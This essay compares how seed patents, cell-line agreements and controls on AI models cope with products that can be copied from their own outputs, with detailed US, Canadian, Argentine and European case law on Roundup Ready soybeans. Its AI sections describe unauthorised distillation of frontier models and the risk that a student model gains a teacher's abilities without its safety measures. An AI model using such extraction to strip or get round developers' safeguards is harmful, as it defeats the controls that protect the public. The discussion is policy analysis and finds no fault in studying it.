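# Controlling technologies that can be copied from their own products: seeds, cell lines and AI models

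## How some products can be used to make more of themselves

A self-reproducing technology is a product whose ordinary use or output lets its holder make more of the same product, or something close to it. Seeds are the oldest example. A farmer who plants a soybean harvests more soybeans, most of which will grow if planted. Laboratories can similarly take a vial of living cells and grow, divide and pass them on. Artificial intelligence (AI) models are a more recent example, because the text that one model writes can be used to train another.

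For decades plant breeders, biotechnology companies, research institutes and governments have tried to keep some control over products that can be used to make more of themselves after the first sale. They have used patents, contracts, seeds whose offspring grow badly or not at all, public registries, royalties and trade sanctions, with uneven results. Several of these methods have reappeared in efforts to control frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time.

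Someone who buys a patented pump can run it for years and will still own one pump. To get a second without paying again, the buyer needs a workshop, parts and enough skill to copy the design. A farmer, however, gets a second generation of seed by planting the first and harvesting the crop. Freeman Rosenzweig (2020), in *A Framework for Patent Exhaustion of Self-Replicating Technologies*, includes cell cultures, vaccines and even a "living" cement in the same class. These products all raise the same legal problem, because using them is hard to distinguish from making more of them. Freeman Rosenzweig also describes a 3D-printed plastic rabbit containing DNA that encodes the instructions for printing more rabbits. It falls outside the class because the rabbit cannot carry out those instructions, so someone with a printer has to.

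### Patents, licences and secrets

A patent is a time-limited right to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention. It covers the knowledge embodied in an object. Its holder can enforce it against people who never signed an agreement, even if they did not know they were infringing.

Patent exhaustion limits that right. An authorised sale ends the patent holder's control over the particular item sold. The buyer of the pump may run it, resell it or scrap it, but may not build a second one, because exhaustion covers using and reselling but not making. This distinction is hard to apply to seeds, since planting is both the normal way to use them and the way to make more. Freeman Rosenzweig describes two extreme readings. In one, exhaustion permits both using and making, so the patent is worth little after the first bag. In the other, it permits neither, so the buyer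 can only resell the seed or ask for permission to plant it. In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the patent holder on deliberate replanting, reasoning that a patent would otherwise protect an invention for just one sale.

This permission is called a licence, and it usually comes with conditions, such as a limit of one crop. If the licence is a contract, its terms bind the people who agreed to them. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

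In a 2012 essay, written while the soybean litigation was on its way to the Supreme Court, the law professor Jeremy Sheff considered whether contracts or secrecy could replace patents on self-replicating inventions. He argued that a company selling such an invention in effect gives its competitors the means to produce it. The company could use contracts to require farmers to sell their crop only to licensed buyers. But farmers would then have to do the policing, with less money and less incentive than the company, and the contract would not bind a rival who got seed from a careless farmer. Alternatively, the company could keep the genes secret by growing and processing the beans itself and selling only oil, feed and other goods that reveal nothing about them. Sheff thought both arrangements were worse for competition than a patent that covers later generations. He limited this argument to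 commodity crops and doubted that one rule could suit every self-replicating technology.

### Distillation

Many AI developers use something close to the secrecy arrangement. They keep a model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, on their own servers and sell only its answers. Unlike soybean oil, which can't be used to grow more soybeans, those answers can be used to train another model.

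Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version a developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, stores the replies, and adjusts the student's parameters until the student gives similar replies to similar prompts. The developer never needs to see the teacher's parameters. A student can learn "quite a bit" this way, according to Quanta Magazine, which reported in 2025 that a Berkeley laboratory had used distillation to train a reasoning model for under $450. (That sum paid for further training of an existing model, not for building one from nothing.)

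Companies routinely distil their own models, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions of large ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as widespread in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on bulk text. Distillation becomes unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of service or access restrictions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, acknowledges that every extraction method it lists also has harmless uses. A developer looking at its own traffic therefore has roughly the same problem as a seed company, because forbidden use can look just like the use that customers pay for.

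A seed, cell or model made from an earlier one is its descendant, whether or not it is an exact copy.

### How fast a leak can grow

US farmers harvest roughly 60 bushels of soybeans for every bushel they plant. USDA's *WASDE* (2026), the US agriculture department's monthly account of crop supply and demand, puts the 2025 harvest at 4,262 million bushels (a bushel of soybeans weighs 60 pounds, or 27 kilograms). Farmers used about 70 million bushels of seed to grow it, so each bushel planted returned about 61. For 2026, Southeast AgNET's *USDA Releases Average Production Numbers* (2026) gives a record forecast of 4.57 billion bushels, or about 63 for each bushel of seed. These ratios are higher than the more familiar yield figure of 53.3 bushels per acre because an acre takes a little less than one bushel of seed.

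Suppose, then, that one bushel escapes its owner's control, that each bushel planted returns 60, and that growers replant everything they harvest.

| Season | Bushels planted | Acres needed | Bushels harvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 4,200 | 216,000 |
| 4 | 216,000 | 250,000 | 13 million |
| 5 | 13 million | 15 million | 778 million |

If each bushel planted yields *m* bushels, one bushel becomes *m* to the power *t* after *t* harvests. American farmers need about 73 million bushels of soybean seed a year, and in this example the fifth harvest is more than ten times that amount.

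The stock of seed would grow even if growers replanted only a small part of each harvest. If they sold nine-tenths for food and feed and kept a tenth for seed, the stock would still grow sixfold a year and would pass the national requirement at the eleventh harvest. It shrinks only when growers keep less than one bushel in sixty. The owner would also have more farms to find each season. If growers replanted the whole harvest and each planted 500 acres, there would be one farm to find in the second season, eight or nine in the third, and about 500 in the fourth.

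Real leaks grow more slowly. Land limits them, since the fifth planting in the table would take up more than a sixth of American soybean land. So does the growing season, because a field usually gives one soybean crop a year. Seed quality matters less than one might expect. Ohio State University (2025) advises that a farmer who wants 120,000 plants an acre needs at least 141,000 seeds if 85% of them germinate and 171,000 if only 70% do, plus extra for seedlings that die in the field. The national return of 60 already reflects ordinary losses of this sort. A grower whose saved seed germinated at 70% instead of 85% would get back about 50 bushels for each one planted, so one bushel would become about 2,500 after two seasons instead of 3,600.

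Biology can limit copying much more strictly. Plants grown from the seed of hybrids do not match their parents, although self-pollinating inbred plants pass on their traits intact. The law can also restrict who sells seed. In the United States, grain elevators, the firms that buy and store farmers' crops, generally may not sell grain as seed. Leaked seed also spreads only if people want it, and breeders keep releasing better varieties, so a variety that spreads slowly may be out of date before it has spread far.

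### Six questions for every case

Whether a control works depends on details that differ a good deal between seeds, cells and models. Asking the same six questions about each reveals those details.

1. Which step does the rule control? A control point is a step at which someone can enforce a rule, such as the sale of seed, its planting, the delivery of grain, access to a model or the supply of chips.
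2. Who may lawfully enforce the rule there? A patent holder can sue a stranger. A company that relies on a contract has to find someone who agreed to it, and only a state can stop a shipment at the border.
3. How does the enforcer recognise a copy? A laboratory can test a bean for a patented gene. A student model has parameters of its own, and nothing in them need match the teacher's.
4. How many parties must the enforcer watch? Ten laboratories and ten thousand farms call for different methods, even under identical rules.
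5. How faithful are the copies? If each generation performs worse than the last, users have a reason to come back and pay.
6. Does the rule reach across borders? Patents are national, and a company that holds one in the United States cannot use it against planting in a country where it has none.

If a rule applies where crops or data pass through only a few parties, there are fewer parties to monitor, but the patent holder or developer may have no legal standing there. By that point, it may also be harder to tell whose seed or model is involved.

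### Protecting revenue and preventing spread

A control's purpose determines what counts as success. Seed patents, breeders' royalties and many cell-line agreements exist largely to bring in money. Sheff gives the usual justification, that if buyers can copy an invention freely, its inventor may never recover the cost of the research. A system with that purpose can tolerate a good deal of evasion. If 1,000 farms each owe $1,000 a year and a fifth of them never pay, the breeder still collects $800,000 a year, and the research can continue if it costs less than that. The breeder can also raise the price or sue some of the evaders later, and a court can award damages to cover the loss.

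A control on a dangerous capability has to meet a stricter standard than a royalty system, where 99% compliance would mean losing 1% of the income. If 100 organisations each hold a copy of a model with such a capability, and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping it secure for a year, the chance that none of them leaks it that year is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Paying damages does not retrieve a copied file, and the recipient can pass it on. Distillation carries a further risk, central to the Frontier Model Forum's case, that the student model may acquire the teacher's abilities without the safety measures that the teacher's developer built around them.

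One leak does not always defeat such a control. Someone who lacks the chips to run a model can do less harm with it, and a delay can help if other people use the time, for instance to repair software that the model could attack. The time available at present is short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It is not known how much of that catching up comes from distillation.

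The same measure can serve both purposes. An AI developer that blocks distillation protects both its sales and its safeguards, but a measure that protects sales well enough may protect the safeguards poorly.

### Where the comparison is weak

A soybean carries its parent's genes and needs only soil, water and care to pass them on. In distillation, a student model acquires only part of what its teacher can do, and someone must supply chips, data and skill. The plastic rabbit has a similar limitation, since its instructions are useless without a printer.

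Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed to approach the frontier several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and calls its own evidence patchy. Smaller models lose more ability when they are trained this way. When developers distilled the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into a set of existing smaller models, the smallest scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Developers trying to catch up also need large-scale trial-and-error training of their own to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. And a developer can withhold its best model from the public, an option that a company selling seed barely has.

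These limits are less reassuring when the concern is a single dangerous ability. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, that same smallest student scored 83.9%, compared with its teacher's 97.3%, and Epoch AI expects much larger savings for anyone who wants only a narrow capability. A copy that is poor overall, and so competes weakly in the market, may still be good enough for someone who needs it for only one task.

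Anyone who obtains the file containing an AI model's parameters has the whole model. They can copy it exactly, as often as they like, without the land or growing season that seeds require.

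## Patented soybeans in the United States

Monsanto, a seed and chemical company in St. Louis that Bayer bought in 2018, began selling Roundup Ready soybeans in 1996. The plants survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate kills most plants by blocking an enzyme they need to grow. Monsanto added a gene for a version of the enzyme that still works when glyphosate is present, together with a piece of virus DNA that switches the gene on. Farmers could then spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.

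Every later generation of seed carries the same gene, so one purchase could in principle supply a farm indefinitely. Monsanto used patents and a contract to prevent that. The patents covered the gene, the plant cells and seeds containing it, and the method of planting the resistant crop and spraying it. The contract, called the Technology Agreement, was a condition of every sale to growers. *Monsanto Co. v. Bowman* (2011), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, lists the grower's four promises: to plant the seed for only one season, not to give it to anyone else for planting, not to save any of the crop for replanting, and not to use the seed for breeding or research. Growers could sell the harvest to a grain elevator, and Monsanto put no conditions on what the elevator did with it.

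A lawsuit from the early 2000s shows how the patent and the contract differed in practice. Homan McFarling signed Monsanto's agreement in 1998, saved part of that year's harvest, planted it in 1999, and did the same again a year later. Monsanto sued him for patent infringement and breach of contract. The contract set damages at 120 times the company's licence fee, and the trial court awarded $780,000. The Federal Circuit threw out the damages clause as an unenforceable penalty, according to the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Soybean Patent Case*. Monsanto then dropped the contract claim and sought damages for patent infringement alone.

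McFarling replied that he owed only the fee of $6.50 for each 50-pound bag of seed. The jury awarded $40 a bag, about $375,000 in all, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Monsanto Co. v. McFarling* (2007). The judges pointed out that licensed farmers had also paid a seed company $19 to $22 a bag, so the real price of using the technology was $25.50 to $28.50. They accepted that the ban on saving seed had a value to Monsanto beyond those payments, for example in helping it recruit seed firms and know the quality of what farmers were planting.

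In *Monsanto v. Scruggs* (2006), the farmers had bought Roundup Ready seed from an authorised seller without signing Monsanto's agreement, so there was no contract to enforce. They saved seed from the crop and replanted it. The Federal Circuit still ruled for Monsanto. It held that buying the seed did not give the farmers a licence to replant, and that the patent was not exhausted for the new seeds they grew because those seeds had never been sold.

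### Bowman's second crop

Vernon Hugh Bowman, a farmer in Knox County, Indiana, kept to the agreement for his main crop. From 1999 to 2007 he planted Roundup Ready seed from Pioneer, a Monsanto licensee, and saved none of the harvest. He also planted a riskier second crop late in the season. He did not want to pay the full price of Pioneer's seed for it, so he bought ordinary soybeans from a local grain elevator. Elevators sell these soybeans, a mixture from many farms, for feed and processing.

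Much of that mixture carried Monsanto's gene. By 2007 farmers were planting nearly 94% of Indiana's soybean acres with herbicide-resistant varieties. In 1999 Bowman sprayed his second crop with glyphosate, partly to kill weeds and partly to see which soybeans would survive. Many survived, and because the spray killed any soybeans without resistance, he harvested resistant seed, which he saved for the next year's second crop. He continued this through 2007, occasionally adding more elevator beans.

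Monsanto wrote to Bowman in June 1999 to warn him that planting unlicensed Roundup Ready seed would infringe its patents, and he explained his methods candidly in letters to the company. Monsanto sued in October 2007. The following month it investigated eight of his fields, totaling 299.1 acres, and confirmed that the second-crop beans contained the patented technology. The trial court awarded the company $84,456.20.

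Monsanto did not object to the main crop. The Technology Agreement covered only seed from Monsanto or a licensed dealer, so Monsanto could not use it against the second crop and relied entirely on its patents.

Bowman's defence was patent exhaustion. Monsanto allowed growers to sell their harvest to elevators, so those sales were authorised, and Bowman argued that they had exhausted the patent on the beans he bought. If he could not plant the beans, he said, exhaustion was useless to anyone who bought a product that reproduces. In the trial court, where he represented himself, he also said that Monsanto could have required growers to deliver patented grain to approved dealers who would keep it separate. That would have moved control from planting to grain delivery, where Monsanto collected royalties in Brazil.

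The Federal Circuit held that even if the elevator's beans were free of the patent, the next generation was a new infringing article. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in May 2013, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. As Freeman Rosenzweig recounts the reasoning, Bowman could resell the beans he had bought, eat them or feed them to his animals, but planting them and harvesting more was making new copies.

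Bowman answered that soybeans replicate naturally, so the bean, not he, had done the copying. The Court called this the "blame-the-bean" defence and replied that he had chosen when to plant, sprayed to kill the plants that lacked the trait, and brought in a much larger harvest than he had sown. SCOTUSblog also quotes the Court's view that if Bowman won, the patent would bring "scant benefit", since rival seed companies could soon reproduce the product and sell it to growers. Kevin Collins, a patent scholar, similarly said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decision closes loophole in Monsanto’s business model* that the ruling stopped Monsanto's customers from setting up "farm-factories" to compete with it.

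The Court also reasoned that if exhaustion allowed replanting, a patent would lose much of its advantage over the separate, weaker protection that Congress had created for plant varieties. That protection gives farmers a statutory right to save seed, while patent law contains no such exception.

Ordinary farming also makes new copies of the gene, so under the ruling it would seem to be an infringement for a farmer to plant even a bag of Monsanto's own seed without a licence. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested at the hearing that this was why Monsanto gave its buyers a licence.

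### Copies that nobody meant to make

The justices limited their decision to Bowman's situation. They did not decide what would happen if an article copied itself outside the purchaser's control, or if copying were "a necessary but incidental step in using the item for another purpose." Their only hint on the second question was a reference to the copyright statute that lets the owner of a computer program copy it when that is necessary to run it.

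Four years later, the Court returned to patent exhaustion in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about refilled printer cartridges. Lexmark had sold cartridges at a discount on the condition that customers use them once and return them. The Court held that the sale ended Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge regardless of any conditions, which the company could enforce only under contract law.

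A one-season limit on seed looks much like a one-use limit on a printer cartridge. The law professor Daryl Lim concluded that seed companies would now have to license their seed instead of selling it. Freeman Rosenzweig disagrees, and her argument is hard to fault, because a refilled cartridge is the same item Lexmark sold, while a harvested bean is a new one that Monsanto never sold.

She applies the same reasoning to the questions the Court left open, asking first whether anyone has acted in a way that uses the patented invention. A neighbour who does nothing with seed that the wind carries onto their land has not acted, and so does not infringe. A neighbour who notices the resistant plants and farms them for their resistance does infringe, and cannot rely on exhaustion because nobody sold those plants. In her oddest case, a buyer takes over a field with a crop already growing. An authorised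 sale frees every seed and cell in the field at that moment from the patent, but nothing that grows afterwards, so the patent could still cover part of a single plant.

The second open question covers research and breeding, where she expects the Court to side with patent holders. Plant variety law exempts both, but the justices had already refused to extend that law's seed-saving exemption to patent law. Lim reads the opinion more generously, as permitting any copying incidental to a lawful use, but the Court left that question open.

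These rules can catch people who don't know they are infringing. At the hearing, Justice Kagan raised the case of a ten-year-old who grows supermarket edamame for a science project and unknowingly plants Roundup Ready beans. Adanna Uwazurike proposed in 2018 that growing a self-replicating product should count as "making" it only when the grower knows that doing so infringes. Lim would put more of the burden on patent holders and seed companies, which understand the technology and can better afford a lawsuit.

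Rogers (2013), in *The Inexhaustible Right to Exclude Reproduction Doctrine*, accepts the ruling but points out that the patent restriction passes with the seed to every later owner, much as a right of way passes with land. Unlike a right of way, though, the restriction is not recorded in any register a buyer could check. He thought this did little harm in 2013, but expected that as sales of patented organisms rose, anyone acquiring a living thing to reproduce it would have to work harder to find out who has rights in it.

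### Investigators, seed cleaners and settlements

Monsanto's agreement also helped the company find growers who broke its terms. Growers had to hand over relevant records within seven days of a written request, let the company inspect their land, and give it access to crop reports and aerial photographs held by the US Department of Agriculture. Since a bag of soybean seed plants about an acre, a farmer who had bought 200 bags but reported 500 acres of soybeans would stand out.

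Barker, Freese and Kimbrell (2013), in *Seed Giants vs. U.S. Farmers*, give the fullest account of what happened next. They wrote it for the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that filed a brief supporting Bowman and joined another suit against Monsanto. They write as opponents of Monsanto, but much of the detail comes from court records. By 2003 Monsanto had assigned 75 employees and a $10 million budget to pursuing farmers over its patents. It ran an anonymous hotline for tips, and press reports and its own statements suggest that it investigated about 500 farmers a year.

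Seed cleaners were especially useful to Monsanto. A farmer who wants to replant harvested soybeans usually pays someone with specialised equipment to remove chaff and weed seeds, so one cleaner's books can identify dozens of seed savers. Monsanto sued Maurice Parr, who ran a mobile cleaning business, for inducing his customers to infringe. He settled after running up more than $25,000 in legal fees before any trial, and his records led to settlements with 11 of his customers. In Missouri, after an anonymous call about the Pilot Grove grain cooperative, the company subpoenaed more than 100 farmers and five years of sales records. It then sued two farmers and settled with 25.

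Some of the investigations went wrong. David Runyon, an Indiana farmer who said he bought unpatented seed from universities, came under suspicion because he also bought glyphosate. Monsanto dropped the matter after he had spent a good deal of money on it. An Illinois couple discovered that someone had forged the husband's signature on a Technology Agreement, but they settled when they could no longer afford to defend themselves. Several states have since required patent holders by law to give notice before sampling a farmer's crop and, in some cases, to take the samples with a state official present.

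Sources largely agree on the number of lawsuits. Monsanto reported on its website that it had filed 145 suits against American farmers since 1997, of which 11 had gone to trial. Barker and colleagues counted 144 by January 2013. The Center for Food Safety made an earlier count in 2005, and No-Till Farmer's *As Numbers Mount, Opposition Arises To Monsanto Lawsuits Against Farmers* reported how many people and states it covered.

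| | 2005 count | January 2013 count |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 90 | 144 |
| Farmers sued | 147 | 410 |
| States | 25 | 27 |
| Total of recorded judgments | $15.3 million | $23.7 million |

Monsanto therefore sued less often in the second period, about seven times a year compared with eleven before. The 72 judgments recorded by the end of 2012 ranged from $5,595 to just over $3 million and averaged about $329,000. A losing defendant could owe much more than the damages. In one case the defendants owed Monsanto $447,797 for infringement, $279,741 for its lawyers, and $75,546 for testing their fields.

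The disagreement is about enforcement that never reached court. Using documents from Monsanto's website, the Center for Food Safety estimated in 2006 that the company had pursued between 2,391 and 4,531 "seed piracy matters" in 19 states and collected between $85.7 million and $160.6 million in settlements. Monsanto later removed the documents, and the settlements are confidential. Both ends of the range give an average of a little over $35,000 a case, roughly a tenth of the average judgment. If the estimate is even approximately right, Monsanto enforced its patents mainly through private settlements, with a small number of lawsuits to show farmers what refusing to settle might cost. Some innocent farmers would also settle because it cost so much less than losing in court, so the number of settlements is a poor measure of how many farmers had saved seed.

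### Seed that blows in

The popular story of a farmer whom Monsanto sued because the wind had carried its seed onto his land comes mostly from *Monsanto Canada v. Schmeiser*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided by five votes to four in 2004. Percy Schmeiser, who grew canola in Saskatchewan, had no licence for Roundup Ready seed, yet nearly all of his crop carried the trait. The first seeds may well have arrived by accident. But Schmeiser had sprayed plants with Roundup and then saved and replanted seed from the survivors, and the court found that he had infringed Monsanto's patent. He did not have to pay Monsanto anything, because he had made no extra profit from the gene.

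Schmeiser used the same method as Bowman in Indiana, and the two courts reached similar conclusions about it. Neither case settled whether a farmer who leaves stray plants alone is liable. In 2005, the Center for Food Safety reported that Monsanto had sued farmers after pollen or seed from other people's crops contaminated their fields. Freeman Rosenzweig, writing in 2020, found no case in which the company had sued over purely inadvertent contamination. Both statements could be true of Schmeiser, who may have first acquired the plants by accident but then grew them deliberately.

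In 2011 the Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association (OSGATA) sued Monsanto on behalf of 60 farms, seed businesses and farming organisations. It asked the court to declare that its members could not be liable if Monsanto's genes turned up in their fields. The trial court dismissed the case because it saw no real dispute to resolve, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2013. By then Monsanto had given assurances that it would not take legal action against growers whose crops might inadvertently contain traces of its genes, and the judges treated those assurances as binding.

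The growers lost the case but gained some protection from it. Ohio State University explains that they can rely on judicial estoppel, a rule that prevents a party from winning a case on one position and later taking the opposite one. Monsanto's assurances cover only trace amounts of the gene, so a grower who unknowingly uses or sells seed with more than that could still face a claim. Monsanto's lawyer had told the Supreme Court in Bowman's case that damages against such a farmer would be zero, since someone who neither wants nor uses the trait would pay no royalty for it. That offers some reassurance about damages, but it doesn't compensate an organic grower whose customers reject the crop.

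### Why most farmers kept buying

Nobody knows how many seed savers Monsanto missed, but the system succeeded in collecting revenue. By 2010, 93% of American soybeans were genetically engineered varieties, and the company could charge for its trait every year, even though any grower could have replanted the crop.

Soybean growers are easy to find because they own or rent land, file crop reports and sell through elevators, and those who save seed generally need a seed cleaner. Anyone can test for the patented trait without a laboratory by spraying a few plants with glyphosate and seeing whether they die. Monsanto also benefited from a single national patent system in which one appeals court heard every case. Its contracts required farmers to bring disputes to courts in or around St. Louis, its home city, although at least one federal judge refused to enforce an earlier version of that clause.

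Damages alone would have been a weak deterrent. A farmer in McFarling's position avoided paying $25.50 to $28.50 for each bag of saved seed and owed $40 a bag if he lost. On those figures, saving seed was profitable for anyone who thought the chance of losing was below about two in three. Counting the cost of cleaning the seed and the value of the beans as grain lowers that threshold, but it stays far above any plausible rate of detection. Legal fees and the possibility of triple damages, which patent law allows, made the risk considerably worse.

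Farmers also had good reason to want the seed. Monsanto's expert in the McFarling case estimated that higher yields were worth $14 to $25 an acre and savings on weed control $26 to $36. The Federal Circuit used a more cautious range of $31 to $61 for the two together, which is still more than the full price of a bag. These figures come from one side's paid witness. They also help explain why farmers adopted the trait more than why they bought fresh seed every year, since saved seed carries the same gene. But many growers had switched from saving seed to buying it before Monsanto's product could have had much effect, so the company was mostly enforcing an existing practice. According to Freeman Rosenzweig, the share of soybean acres planted with purchased seed rose from 55% in 1982 to 81% in 1997, the year after the first Roundup Ready sales.

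Grain elevators across the Midwest held enormous quantities of viable Roundup Ready soybeans carrying the patented gene, and Monsanto had authorised the sales that put them there. Monsanto could tolerate this because nearly all of those beans became feed or oil, and the few buyers who planted them had to do so in open fields, where a crop took months to grow.

### Prices, concentration and research

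Critics argue that this control harmed farmers and reduced competition. Barker and colleagues point out that farmers and public institutions had bred most American crops without patents, and that public-sector seed still covered 70% of soybean acres in 1980. After patents on plants became available in 1985, chemical companies bought up seed companies. Larger firms absorbed at least 200 independent seed firms between 1996 and 2009, and by 2013 Monsanto, DuPont and Syngenta held 53% of the global commercial seed market. Barker and colleagues blame the patent system for rising seed prices and for less independent research, since the licences forbid most experiments on the seed.

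Seed companies reply that they could not afford the research otherwise. Freeman Rosenzweig cites a 2018 industry estimate that a new crop variety costs between $1 million and $7 million to develop over about eight years. Bringing a new engineered trait to market costs about $136 million over 13 years. Rogers agrees that a broader exhaustion rule might discourage investment in such products.

The timing is strong evidence that patents contributed to concentration in the seed industry, but they were not the only cause. A few large firms already dominated seed production for major field crops before engineered traits arrived, partly because farmers had to buy hybrid corn seed again each year. The cost of developing a trait also favours big companies under any legal system. Patents added a reason for companies with valuable genes to own seed firms, which could get those genes into farmers' fields.

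The McFarling record shows a direct effect on prices. Monsanto's $6.50 fee added about a third to what a farmer paid the seed company for a bag. Without the ban on saving seed, farmers could also have avoided most of the remaining cost after the first year. They may not have been worse off overall, because the same record suggests that the trait was worth more to them than the seed cost. Patents are supposed to raise prices for a while, and the development figures support having some protection of that kind. But the figures do not establish that this protection had to include a ban on replanting for the full life of the patent, or that Monsanto's prices were no higher than its research required. The long record of public breeding shows that there are ways to pay for better crops other than sales revenue, although public breeders did not bring Roundup Ready soybeans to market.

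Monsanto's last patent on the first-generation Roundup Ready trait expired in time for the 2015 season. American farmers could then lawfully save and replant soybeans with that trait, provided that no other patent or contract covered the variety. The University of Arkansas released a Roundup Ready soybean that growers were free to keep for seed. By then Monsanto had been selling a successor, Roundup Ready 2 Yield, for several years. The successor was also patented, so farmers who wanted the newer varieties still had to buy seed every spring.

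## Patented soybeans and cotton in Argentina, Brazil and India

Monsanto's system for controlling its soybeans in the United States depended on a patent that covered every generation of seed. The company never had a patent on these soybeans in Argentina, and farmers there could lawfully replant them from the start. It held patents in Brazil, but growers had smuggled the seed in years before the government allowed anyone to plant it. Indian farmers have twice adopted genetically modified cotton that regulators had not approved.

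### Argentina, where the trait had no patent

Argentina approved Roundup Ready soybeans in 1996, the year they went on sale in the United States. According to *How Argentine Farmers Overpowered Monsanto* (Filomeno, 2013), the gene arrived through the seed firm Asgrow, which had licensed it from Monsanto and whose Argentine business passed to Nidera, a seed company based in Rotterdam. Nidera sold the seed widely and did not ask farmers to sign a contract.

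Monsanto obtained its American patent in July 1990 but did not ask Argentina to recognise it until April 1995. The Argentine government replied that applicants had to apply within one year of their first filing anywhere in the world, and that a gene already released in the country was no longer new. In October 2000 the Argentine Supreme Court, in a case involving Unilever, refused to revalidate foreign patents, including Monsanto's. Filomeno leaves open whether the company misjudged how well the soybeans would do or deliberately chose not to apply sooner.

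That left the seed law of 1973, which gives breeders rights over their varieties but lets farmers save seed from their own harvest without permission or payment. Farmers may not sell that seed to others, but many did, in a trade that Technology Networks says was nicknamed "white bag".

American growers complained to Congress that they were paying more for seed than their Argentine competitors. BioCentury's *Crying foul for soy, in Argentina* (2000) reported that a 50-pound bag of Roundup Ready seed cost $20 to $23 in the United States but $12 to $15 in Argentina, because Monsanto had to compete with the black market there. The figures came from the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Its report, *Prices of Genetically Modified Seeds*, found no such gap for Bt corn, which has a gene for insect resistance. The likely reason is that corn growers mostly plant hybrids, so nobody could undercut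 the seed companies by selling grain from last year's crop as seed.

Within a few years virtually all Argentine soybeans carried the trait. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, quotes newspaper advertisements in which Monsanto put certified seed at no more than 18% of the 14 million hectares planted in 2003–04. That means farmers sowed at least 11.5 million hectares with saved or illegally sold seed. Monsanto was campaigning for royalties when it published the figure, which includes both farmers who lawfully saved their own seed and those who bought it from a neighbour. Monsanto could still earn money from these farmers by selling them Roundup, which they could spray on copied soybeans as well as on purchased ones. Technology Networks notes that the company made much of its Argentine income from Roundup.

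From 1999 the seed companies' association asked farmers to sign contracts agreeing to pay royalties on saved seed and to admit inspectors. The four main farm organisations denounced the inspections, and the scheme never covered much of the crop. In 2004, after Monsanto announced that it was leaving the Argentine soybean business, the agriculture secretariat proposed a fee on farmers' grain sales, with the money going to seed companies. The farm organisations rejected this too, and one of them reminded the government that their sector had paid 9.2 billion pesos in export taxes the year before.

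### Why the patent did not reach soy meal

Monsanto did have a patent in Europe, which imported Argentine soy meal, the animal feed left after processors crush soybeans and remove the oil. In December 2004 the company wrote to 20,000 Argentine growers, saying it would use its patents in importing countries to collect royalties. It told exporters to pay $15 a metric ton or risk lawsuits in Europe, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto "hoodlum-like" says Argentine government*. When the threats did not work, it sued the importers. Courts in Britain and Spain ruled against it in 2007.

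Customs officers in Amsterdam detained three cargoes of Argentine soy meal in 2005 and 2006 and released them after Monsanto took samples. The company's tests found both the enzyme that resists glyphosate and the DNA that encodes it. In *Monsanto v. Cefetra*, a Dutch court accepted that Monsanto had proved the patented DNA was present in one of the cargoes. The court was unsure whether this was enough for infringement and referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

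A European directive of 1998 extends a patent on genetic information to any material that contains the information and in which it "performs its function". The ruling, reproduced in full in the European Patent Office's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) dated 6 July 2010* (2010), depends on that verb being in the present tense. The function of Monsanto's gene is to protect a living plant from weedkiller. There is no reason to spray meal with weedkiller, and the gene could not protect the meal if someone did, because meal is dead plant material.

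Monsanto replied that the gene had performed its function earlier, in the Argentine field, and that someone could in principle extract it from the meal and put it into a living cell, where it would function again. The judges rejected both arguments because one or the other would always be true, so the condition in the directive would exclude nothing. If somebody moved the gene into a new cell, the patent might cover that cell, but still not the meal.

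Monsanto also argued that it was claiming the DNA itself, which Dutch law protected whether or not the DNA was performing its function. The Court answered that the directive allows a patent on a DNA sequence only if the applicant states the sequence's function, and protects the sequence only where it can perform that function. Member states could not offer broader protection, even for patents older than the directive, such as Monsanto's.

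The decision is limited to dead material. The judges did not have to consider shipments of whole soybeans, which can still grow. The Dutch court had also remarked that it mattered somewhat that Argentine growers had profited from the invention without paying for it. But a company with no rights in the country where farmers planted its seed could not make up for that by suing buyers of the feed.

### Testing grain at Argentine ports

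Monsanto prepared more carefully for its next soybean, Intacta, which resists insects as well as glyphosate. From 2011 it asked growers who wanted the new varieties to sign contracts that included royalties on saved seed. It also arranged for many of the ports and grain handlers in the north of the country to collect the royalties. More than 70% of growers paid in advance when they bought their seed, the company said in a news report reproduced by GMWatch. Growers had good reason to pay in advance if the buyer of their crop would be checking for the gene.

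Monsanto asked exporters in Argentina to inspect shipments for soybeans whose growers had not paid royalties, but the government insisted that such inspections needed its approval. Monsanto then said it would suspend future soybean technologies in the country, as Fortune (2016) reported in May. The two sides settled in June. According to Genetic Literacy Project (2016), they agreed that the state seed institute, Inase, would oversee the detection of Intacta crops, and the agriculture minister said state control would ensure that companies could collect their royalties.

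By December farmers and seed companies were negotiating over a bill that would make farmers pay royalties for three seasons after they first bought the seed. The companies wanted a longer period, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Argentina’s soy farmers, seed sellers near agreement on GMO seed royalties* (2016). Monsanto had gained more from the prospect of tests at the port than from a decade of argument about planting, although it needed the state's consent to run the tests.

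### Smuggled soybeans in Brazil

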